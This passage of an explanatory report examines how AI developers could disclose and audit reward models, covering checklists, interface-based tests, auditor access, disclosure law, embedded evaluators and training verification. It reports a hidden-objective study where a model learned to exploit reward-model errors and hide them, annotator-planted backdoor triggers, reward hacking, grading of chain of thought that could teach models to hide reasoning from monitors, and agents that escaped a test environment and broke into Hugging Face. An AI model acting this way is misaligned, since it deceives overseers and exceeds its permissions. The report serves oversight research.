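| Stage | What the company would describe | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Pretraining and its data | Biases that were there before any human feedback |
| Feedback | How it selected and trained annotators | Malicious, unrepresentative or unqualified annotators |
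| Feedback | How it chose the examples they judged | Unrepresentative examples, or too few deliberately difficult ones |
| Feedback | The type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores | Feedback that is too scarce or too crude |
| Feedback | Quality checks and consistency between annotators | Careless or unreliable judgements |
| Reward model | The loss function and the treatment of disagreement | A poor match between the formula and how people judge |
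| Reward model | Test results, including attempts to make it fail | Scores that reward the wrong things |
| Policy | Test results, including for risky abilities such as deceiving people | Faults in the finished assistant |

The checklist also asks for reports on audits and expected failures, and for plans to monitor and correct problems after release.

A few written facts can reveal a lot, as OpenAI's account of its early annotators shows. OpenAI selected people whose judgements agreed with those of its researchers. About half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. They say the cause is unclear, but they see a clear selection effect in the way OpenAI gathered its judgements. From these facts alone, readers can suspect that the choice of annotators contributed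 to the bias, but they would need the comparisons or the reward model to test this.

Other items show only whether a company has thought about a risk. For example, an annotator who is free to choose the topic could plant a hidden trigger in the assistant by rewarding harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. A company that takes examples from a public app would have to describe its defences against such poisoning, but the description can't prove that nobody got past them.

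The checklist dates from 2023 and is designed for a single reward model. It has no items for the number of graders, their weights, or the size of the KL penalty. In April 2025, OpenAI could have filled in both reward model items for GPT-4o's primary grader without mentioning that a new signal from users had weakened that grader's influence.

An older proposal, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), would have come closer to exposing the change. It describes a document that a developer updates for as long as its system is in use. The document's six sections cover basic details, what the system optimises for, whom it affects, and how the developer built, tested and will maintain it. The developer reports whether the reward combines several terms, how it decided on their scaling, and any known cases of reward hacking. The last part is a changelog,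 where the developer records each update and the reason for it.

Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from earlier kinds of documentation, such as model cards, which describe a model at one moment. They reason that a deployed system changes its surroundings. For example, users react to a chatbot, the developer trains the next version on their reactions, and users whose habits the earlier version shaped then use the new one.

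"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" includes a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022, based on public documents and help from Meta's team. The entry on performance metrics lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on every message. A user who votes down can choose a reason, such as that the message was off topic, rude or nonsensical. According to the entry on data flow, Meta planned to retrain the chatbot but hadn't said when or on which data. The entry also raises the question of how Meta would weigh users' votes against labels from the paid workers behind the original training. OpenAI faced a similar question when it added users' votes to the rewards for GPT-4o.

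In the evaluation entry, paid workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. When explaining why a message from the smaller version of the chatbot was bad, workers more often called it off topic, while users more often called it rude. A developer that switches from paid workers to users may therefore change which faults it penalises, even if the two groups mostly agree on which messages are bad.

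The entry on how Meta measured the reward is blank, although Meta had shared the underlying language model with researchers and its staff helped with the report. Such gaps are useful to outsiders because they show which questions the developer still has to answer. A false entry is harder to deal with, because readers can compare a report with the company's other statements and with the assistant's behaviour, but they can't check what it says about a grader they have never been able to test.

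### Which tests would work through an interface

Query access would let researchers check some of those statements. Most published tests of open reward models use only the models' scores, so they should also work on a model that stays on the developer's computers.

| Test | Scores needed | Is an interface enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank every token as a one-word answer | About 128,000 or 256,000 per question | Yes, if the limit on queries is high |
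| Score 263 agency and communion words on 54 questions | About 14,200 | Yes |
| Compare the model's ranking of Wikipedia items with people's | More than 7,300 | Yes |
| Compare accuracy in mainstream English and African American Language | About 7,400 | Yes |
| Add a suspected habit to one answer and remove it from another | 4 per habit | Yes |
| Search for extreme longer answers using gradients | – | No |
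| Trace a score through the network's layers | – | No |
| Retrain the model to remove a fault | – | No |

The search for longer answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* needs the weights to calculate which token swaps are most likely to change the score. With only an interface, a researcher could try swaps and keep the ones that work, but this would take many more queries. The weights also allow a check that Lambert and colleagues suggest, which is to have the reward model write text. A reward model built from a language model can often still do this, and the text may indicate whether training is going as intended.

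The usefulness of these tests would depend on the developer's rules. Researchers need exact scores, because rounding could hide a small but consistent penalty for naming a group. They need to know which version they are querying and, if the reward model is generative, to see its critiques. They also need permission to publish their findings, or the public will learn only what the developer approves.

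High query limits create a risk that someone will copy the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained their small reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by InstructGPT's reward model. Labelling that many comparisons takes at most 200,000 scores, fewer than it takes to rank every token in a 256,000-token vocabulary as an answer to a single question. But one-word answers would be poor training data for a general-purpose copy, so a developer could allow millions of queries about them while limiting queries about full-length answers. It could also restrict access to researchers who agree not to train on the scores.

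Researchers, in turn, have to trust the developer's answers, and a contract can't solve that problem. The developer could connect the interface to a reward model with fewer flaws than the one it used in training, or adjust the scores for words likely to embarrass it.

### How much access do auditors need?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much different kinds of access help an auditor, including one who faces a dishonest developer. For each of three tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's work, and varied the information each probe received. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the system's final output. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind the output, and then the internal activity of the system's layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The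 researchers also varied the size of the probes and the number of queries. They call the queries "data", but they didn't test access to training data.

The table gives errors for the first task and AUROC for the other two. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random bad response as more suspicious than a random honest one. It is 0.50 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

| Task | Systems audited | Effect of more queries | Effect of deeper access |
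|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect responses that the developer had swapped for the response to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | AUROC rose by 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | AUROC rose by 0.13 with one layer, and little after that |

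None of these systems was a reward model, but the first task closely resembles a common way of testing one. A researcher who suspects a penalty for African American Language compares average scores for two sets of texts. That comparison requires only the model's outputs, so someone with access only to an interface can make it, and extra queries should help more than the weights would.

The second task addresses the worry about doctored scores. The simulated developer looked for a similar input that the classifier had placed in the opposite category with about the same confidence, and reported that input's result instead. Probes that received only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Giving probes the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input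 0.05. A reward model's score contains more information than a yes-or-no prediction, so outsiders might do somewhat better than the weakest probes, but they would still struggle to catch a careful developer from the scores alone.

An auditor on the developer's premises can more easily check that the public interface returns the same scores as the stored reward model, by running both on a sample of texts. Training records could show whether the stored model was used to train the assistant, and whether the developer's list of graders is complete. These checks are narrow, but they would make documentation and query access much more valuable to everyone else.

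In the lie-detection task, more transcripts could partly make up for less internal access, and vice versa. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes with 100 transcripts and access to one layer. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer reached 0.98. How well one resource substituted for the other depended on the system. Probes using only the text of replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral, where access to deeper layers continued to improve results. An access rule based on tests of one company's model could therefore give auditors too little access to examine another's.

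The probes were trained on one kind of lie, told under instructions to deceive. With full access and the most data, their AUROC was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. Training on more transcripts often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes overfit to the familiar ones. An auditor whose tools detect known faults almost perfectly could still miss a new kind. These results are a lower bound on what each level of access allows, because Goyal and colleagues tried only certain probe designs and another method might do better.

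The terms of an audit can matter as much as the technical access. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation that followed a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the report. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. If outsiders audited a company's graders on similar terms, the public couldn't check the conclusions, and their value would depend on the auditors' independence.

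### An assistant with a hidden objective

An assistant may pursue what it believes the graders reward, so auditors may also have to look for an aim that isn't in any reward model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. For example, it believed that reward models score recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, and that they penalise a particular feature of code in the Kotlin programming language. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed errors, and further training taught it to conceal them.

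The researchers then had auditors investigate the model. According to Goyal and colleagues, those with access to the weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model through an interface did not.

Access to the training data plausibly explains this difference, because whatever instilled the 52 specific beliefs was part of the training. An auditor who finds text about reward models and chocolate knows which behaviour to test. But the successful auditors also had the weights, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. To measure that, researchers would need some teams with only the data and others with only the weights.

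The experiment also shows that a published reward model may not explain an assistant's aims. The assistant's beliefs about reward models were false, so an inspector who tested a real one would have had no reason to expect chocolate in every recipe. The assistant's own training history would have been more informative.

A planted objective is an imperfect stand-in for one that develops by accident. Auditors could succeed by finding a few of the 52 beliefs and noticing the common theme, whereas a real assistant might have a single odd preference with no obvious source in its data. Only one team worked without the weights and data, so its failure may partly reflect its methods or luck. The result is good evidence that access through an interface can be insufficient, but weak evidence about how often it will be.

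### Working backwards from public language models

If a base model and its tuned version are both public, outsiders can calculate the implicit reward without the developer's cooperation. Suppose the base model gives the user with the weak business plan a flattering answer 10% of the time and a candid one 90% of the time, while the tuned version gives them 40% and 60% of the time. With β as the KL penalty, the implied difference in reward is

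r(flattering) − r(candid) = β × log(0.4 / 0.1) − β × log(0.6 / 0.9) = β × log 6 ≈ 1.79β

If β was 1, tuning changed the model as if flattery scored 1.79 points higher than candour. If β was 0.1, a lead of 0.18 points would explain the same change. Outsiders who don't know β can still compare cases. If the same calculation for a different business plan gives 0.60β, the implied lead for flattery there is about a third as large.

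The implicit reward combines the effects of all the graders, including any the developer never mentioned, and of training in which the model imitated written examples. For someone who wants to know what tuning favoured overall, it can be more useful than one grader out of several. But outsiders can't use it to tell which part of the training caused the flattery or whether the developer intended it.

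Christian and colleagues extended the idea to two models from different companies. Mathematically, almost any language model can be treated as a version of any other that has been tuned for some reward. They asked which reward would turn Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) into Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and used that reward to score more than 85,000 tokens as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever.

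The plain formula gave too much importance to tokens that neither model would use. Suppose one model gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million. The logarithm of that ratio is 6.9, while a word that rises from 20% to 40% gets only 0.69. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

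Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The scrap of code now scores 0.000003 and the word scores 0.21. To check the method, the team trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The weighted score identified those words better than any alternative they tried.

In the comparison between the original Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" had the second-lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting symbol. The team repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

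This is strong evidence of a consistent difference between the two families on this question. It is much weaker evidence of what Meta or Google rewarded, because the models also differ in their pretraining, and the team found the same leanings before either company had tuned its model to follow instructions. Comparing each company's base model with its own tuned version would come closer to showing what the tuning favoured. Also, because the weighted score depends on how common each answer is, it is useful for finding words but can't be used as the reward in the training formula.

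A closed developer could support this kind of analysis by letting researchers query the probabilities of both the base model and the finished assistant.

*Diff Mining* (2026) uses a related comparison to find out what a model learned during fine-tuning. It looks for the tokens whose raw scores, which a language model converts into probabilities, changed the most. The paper applied this method to the model with 52 false beliefs about reward models. The tokens that stood out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and several of the highest-ranked were forms of "AI", the subject the beliefs had in common. The method recovered these clues to the hidden objective from the models themselves, even though the model had been trained to conceal its beliefs. The researchers could match the tokens against a list of the planted beliefs. An auditor without that list would have to ask the model for recipes,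 with and without a reason to include chocolate, to find out why that token stood out.

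## What do developers disclose today, and what does the law require?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they test their assistants and how they want them to behave, but the sections on training are short. As of December 2026, no rule in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to publish a reward model or routinely show one to a regulator. The closest thing to an inspection is OpenAI's voluntary plan, announced in November, to let outside organisations study parts of its training, including the rewards from some training runs.

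### What system cards contain

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, mostly to report safety tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section "Model Data and Training" has only two short paragraphs about how OpenAI made the model. The first describes Astra as "trained on diverse datasets and filtered through our data processing pipeline". The second explains that reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's models to reason before they answer and to follow its policies. Neither paragraph identifies who or what grades the answers.

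The same section was slightly fuller in OpenAI's card for the previous generation, GPT-5.6. It listed public, partner and user data, as well as information from "human trainers and researchers". The section on Astra no longer mentions trainers or researchers.

Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, and states that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Readers therefore know whether training rewards or penalises some behaviours. They would also need to know what detects the cheating, how large the penalty is, and what happens when a cheating answer also earns points for solving the task.

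OpenAI is much more exact about its tests. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7, a calculation anyone can check. NVIDIA has published similar details about the brevity bonuses it used in training, so a developer can disclose such rules for rewards too, although a competitor would learn more from them than from a test correction.

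OpenAI also commented in September on whether its graders score the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's monitoring systems check this text for signs of misbehaviour. If graders also rewarded it, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks good but hides what it is doing. Astra had become better during training at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI was still investigating the cause, but was "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures".

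OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because a company can be mistaken about what its own graders take as input. OpenAI admitted that it had accidentally given graders the chain of thought in some of the training for recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly supports OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Outsiders could review that analysis because OpenAI had written up the mistake, without publishing any of the graders.

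Anthropic describes its data in similarly general terms. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 says they were trained on "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet ...", along with synthetic data. The card for Claude Opus 5 has a separate section on crowd workers, the people Anthropic hires online. That section and the one on training data must be brief, because the contents list puts both on page 10, along with the section on usage policy. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 went through "substantial post-training" (training after the model has learned to predict text) to align its behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should think and act. Anthropic does not identify there the graders that applied this standard.

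### Scores on the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares a broader set of companies, including Google, Meta and xAI. Researchers score each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

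The average had been 37 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), so most of the gain between the first two editions had disappeared by the third. Part of the fall comes from a change in the test. The researchers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The group of companies also changed, with 10 in the first edition, 14 in the second and 13 in the third.

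Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted their own transparency reports for the 2025 edition, while the researchers prepared the reports on Anthropic and xAI. The researchers assessed Gemini 2.5, Llama 4, o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, all of which their developers have since replaced. The scores are therefore better evidence of each company's disclosure practices in 2025 than of what it discloses about its current assistant.

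A total score is also a crude measure of openness about rewards. One indicator in the first edition was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid for data labour. A company could earn that point without revealing what it told those workers to prefer. It could also lose points for not disclosing its computing power or energy use, even if it published every preference comparison it had collected.

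### Stated aims and applied rewards

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are much easier to read than a reward model, and a citizen who dislikes a rule can quote it and object.

Neither document can serve as a reward by itself, because training needs examples and scores. Someone has to turn a sentence such as "be honest with the user" into example conversations, or into criteria that a grader can apply to thousands of answers. Readers can't tell from the published sentence how much weight that grader has relative to other graders.

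A developer can train a model on examples that teach it what a specification's rules mean, and can also reward it for following them. For Astra, OpenAI describes working through many varied examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply in real situations. OpenAI also uses agreement with the Model Spec as one of its reward signals. A model could explain the rules perfectly and still break them if other rewards favoured doing so, as probably happened with the GPT-4o update.

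There is now some direct evidence that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what graders prefer over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, summarises this finding from the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI. OpenAI had proposed testing this kind of conflict. The result doesn't mean that models usually do this, but it does mean that a specification can become a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour during training if the graders depart from it.

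Even so, outsiders need the specification to interpret what they find in a grader. If a reward model penalises answers that take sides in a political dispute, that fits a specification calling for neutrality but looks like a fault under one calling for frank opinions.

### What European law requires

The most relevant requirement is in the European Union's AI Act, which makes developers of general-purpose AI models keep technical documentation of the training process, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also record where their data came from and how they selected it. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also cover adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

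A full answer to the question about optimisation would list the graders, their weights and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the Act does not mention reward models, and a developer might try to satisfy the requirement with a general description of its methods. Outsiders can't check which answer companies give, because this documentation is not public. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for it. Businesses that build products on a model receive a separate, more practical set of documents.

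The Commission can also demand additional information to assess whether a developer has complied, and it can evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. These powers might extend to a grader if the Commission needed it to understand the assistant. The Commission would decide this case by case, and the results would not automatically become public.

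A private reward model probably doesn't have to meet these requirements itself. The Act's duties apply to general-purpose models that companies place on the market, and a network that only returns a number is not general-purpose. A generative reward model can do many more tasks, but a developer that uses it only for internal training isn't placing it on the market. The reward model would then appear in the documentation only as part of how the developer trained the assistant.

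Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office a report that includes the principles a model is meant to follow, how it should rank them, and the topics on which it should refuse to help. The AI Office therefore receives this information even from a company that has not published a model specification. Signatories have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI has signed the Code, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

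### The public summary of training content

The AI Act also requires each developer to publish a summary of its training content on an official form. One purpose is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so most of the form's questions are about where text, images, audio and video came from. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contains nothing about reward models, preference comparisons or annotator instructions.

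Three of OpenAI's answers partly relate to reward models. In the first, OpenAI states that it may train on users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It doesn't distinguish between training a model to imitate text from a conversation and using a thumbs-up as a reward. That distinction would help readers judge whether OpenAI still uses a signal like the one in the GPT-4o update.

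The second answer covers synthetic data, some of which OpenAI generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models to create examples for purposes such as instruction following and safety. The form asks about AI-generated content, and OpenAI's answer does not mention models' verdicts on answers. A language model that scored millions of answers but wrote no training text could shape an assistant's values, but this part of the form has no clear place to disclose it.

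In the third answer, under "other sources", OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on a wide variety of tasks, and gives the example of experienced professionals who helped to represent real office work. Preference comparisons from paid annotators could belong here. If so, the law has led OpenAI to say publicly that such work may exist, but not how many comparisons were made, which groups made them, or what rules they followed.

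### What California and New York require

California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used, including those for fine-tuning. The summary must cover the datasets' sources, their approximate size, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. For labelled data, it must also describe the types of labels.

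Preference data is labelled data, so AB 2013 probably comes closer than the EU's form to requiring developers to tell the public that it exists. But a developer could describe the type of label as "human ratings of helpfulness and safety" without revealing any of the judgements. The law doesn't require developers to publish the comparisons, the annotators' instructions or the trained reward model.

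California's other law, SB 53, concerns catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from models used only inside the company. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the removal as far as protecting those secrets allows.

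A grader that taught an assistant to hide its actions from its monitors could matter to such an assessment, but one that favoured a political party, flattery or a particular dialect generally would not. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives outsiders some protection against dishonest risk reports, but little against misleading accounts of ordinary values.

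New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The Act does not require them to publish graders or preference data.

Companies have organised their compliance documents around the same risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers catastrophic risks under SB 53 and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act, and applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI said at the time that its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most serious dangers from its models, remained the foundation.

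New federal law might not change this focus. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety regulation based on models' capabilities and would support state laws until Congress acted. Rules based on capabilities would not necessarily require developers to explain which answers they reward in training.

The table sets out the closest requirement in each case.

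| Rule | Closest requirement | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | What the model is designed to optimise for, and how the developer trained it | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Principles the model should follow and how it should rank them | AI Office; the public may see a summary |
| EU summary of training content | Sources of training data, including users, vendors and other models | The public |
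| California AB 2013 | Summary of datasets, including types of labels | The public |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk framework and assessments | The public, with some reports only for the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | The public for the framework; the state for incidents |

A lawsuit can lead to the release of documents that these rules let developers keep private. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In such a case, the state can ask a court to order the release of internal records, which might include records of how OpenAI rewarded its agents, though the court could also keep them sealed.

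### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, after the break-in, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

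On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four evaluators. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Depending on the task, evaluators may receive source code, training data, technical documentation, and saved versions of a model from different points in training.

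Apollo Research's assessment is the most relevant to reward models. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, Apollo will receive the results of reinforcement learning runs, with the rewards and any available reasoning. It can also query versions of the models from partway through training.

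With these records, Apollo could compare several attempts at the same task to check whether the ones that evaded a safeguard earned higher rewards. This would be direct evidence of what OpenAI's training encouraged, including the combined effect of all the graders. But the records would be less flexible than query access to the graders, because they couldn't show how a grader would have scored a kind of deception that no model tried during the run.

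The other three assessments cover different parts of the process. According to ITPro, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training. It wants to learn how well those tests capture behaviours "like deception, manipulation, and reward hacking" (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, 2026).

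Some researchers think OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. He had spoken of "employee-like access", but in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators' access was very narrow. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

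Von Arx's objection matters particularly for graders, because an evaluator can inspect every grader on a list and still miss one that the list omits. An engineer who worked on the training run might point out the omission in a short conversation, or the evaluator might find it in an old message.

The terms on publication are stronger. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and quotes Apollo's conditions. Apollo will publish two reports, one of them on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects what readers can check. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo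 can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

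## Can transparency take the place of trust in AI labs?

The evaluators inside OpenAI will see training records that the public won't, so anyone who relies on their reports has to trust the evaluators as well as OpenAI. People could examine a published reward model themselves instead of relying on evaluators, but publishing it helps only if they can use it to check what they would otherwise have to take on trust.

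### What trust and accountability involve

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from her Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that people need trust because no guarantee is complete. To trust a company, in her sense, is to rely on what it says or promises without proof. Checks can reduce this reliance but not eliminate it. After auditors examine a company's accounts, people still have to decide whether to trust the auditors.

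In a 2009 address to the symposium *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill distinguished trust, which one party gives another, from trustworthiness, which depends on honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. She thinks people should aim to trust those who deserve it, rather than simply to trust more. They usually need to judge particular claims, not whole organisations. Someone could reasonably trust OpenAI to report a test score correctly but doubt its judgement about whether ChatGPT flatters people.

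Transparency means making information about a system or organisation available to outsiders. O'Neill doubts that it does much for trust. She argues that deception damages trust but secrecy often doesn't. Patients, for example, trust doctors who keep confidences. People may also write bland or evasive reports if they know that everyone will read them, and large amounts of information help little unless readers already trust whoever sorts it. She thinks it does help if people can trace a specific claim to its source and check it.

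Her historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She points out that reported trust in British institutions fell while transparency grew. But she also argues that polls about trust are a poor guide to whom people actually rely on, so they are weak evidence against transparency.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency can give the forum information, but Bovens says it isn't enough for accountability because it doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise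 an organisation. A company that publishes a reward model could earn that praise even if no forum can question the company.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford challenge the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. Two of the ten limits of transparency they describe are that disclosure may change nothing if an organisation is powerful enough to endure exposure, and that a snapshot of a changing system soon goes out of date. Even people with full access may not understand a system. Google's engineers, for example, could not say precisely why the company's photo software had labelled Black people "gorillas". Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across the whole system, including its code, data, people and institutions, instead of inside one part.

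Their advice fits reward models well, because training with the same reward model can produce different assistants depending on the starting model, the KL penalty and the other graders. Their point about seeing and understanding is weaker here, because they also write that people learn how a complex system behaves by interacting with it, and a published reward model allows this. Nobody can understand a model by reading 8 billion weights, but researchers can run it on a whole vocabulary and study the scores.

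### Five conditions for replacing trust

For publication to replace trust in a developer, five things would have to be true:

1. The published reward model is the one that trained the assistant.
2. The developer has left out nothing important.
3. Someone competent examines what the developer published.
4. The findings reach people who can act on them.
5. The developer bears a cost for the faults.

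The early advocates' argument, set out earlier in four premises, took an honest release for granted. The first two conditions do not.

### Proving which reward model a developer used

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could in theory make verifiable claims about their training data but tended to make general ones that nobody could check, especially about reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

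The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to make a different file that matches. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the general idea as a commitment, which fixes a large piece of data so that its owner can't change it later. A developer could publish a reward model's fingerprint before training an assistant and release the reward model's weights afterwards, and anyone could check that they match.

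Publishing a reward model's fingerprint before releasing the model would stop a developer from cleaning up the model in between, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had trained anything with it. A dishonest developer could also publish ten fingerprints and later release only the reward model that looked best, so developers would need to state in advance which fingerprint belongs to which assistant.

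Showing that a published reward model was used to train a particular assistant requires a record of the training. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and lists the data used between them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains how a verifier could repeat the training for some of these intervals and compare the results with the saved copies. But according to *SciCheck* (2026), later research showed that a dishonest developer could construct a log that passes this check for less than honest training would cost.

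*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents checks that caught all the attacks then known. One requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Another tests whether a model trained on a given example, using the fact that models briefly overfit to data they have just learned from. However, the developer has to show the verifier confidential data, weights and code, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out.

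Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep more of this private. Their software records every training update in a signed chain, with fingerprints of the model before the update, the data, and the model afterwards. Each "after" fingerprint has to match the next "before" fingerprint, so any training outside the log leaves a break. The software also repeats a random sample of updates to check them. If it repeats each update with probability p and the developer has falsified k of them, then, ignoring other ways to cheat,

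chance of missing every false update = (1 − p)^k

With a 1% sample, 100 false updates would escape notice 37% of the time, but 500 would escape less than 1% of the time.

On a model with about 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. However, Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter the disguised program that signs the log, and a leading AI company would have more resources than most to try. To cover a reward model, the logged updates would also have to include the step that scores the assistant's answers.

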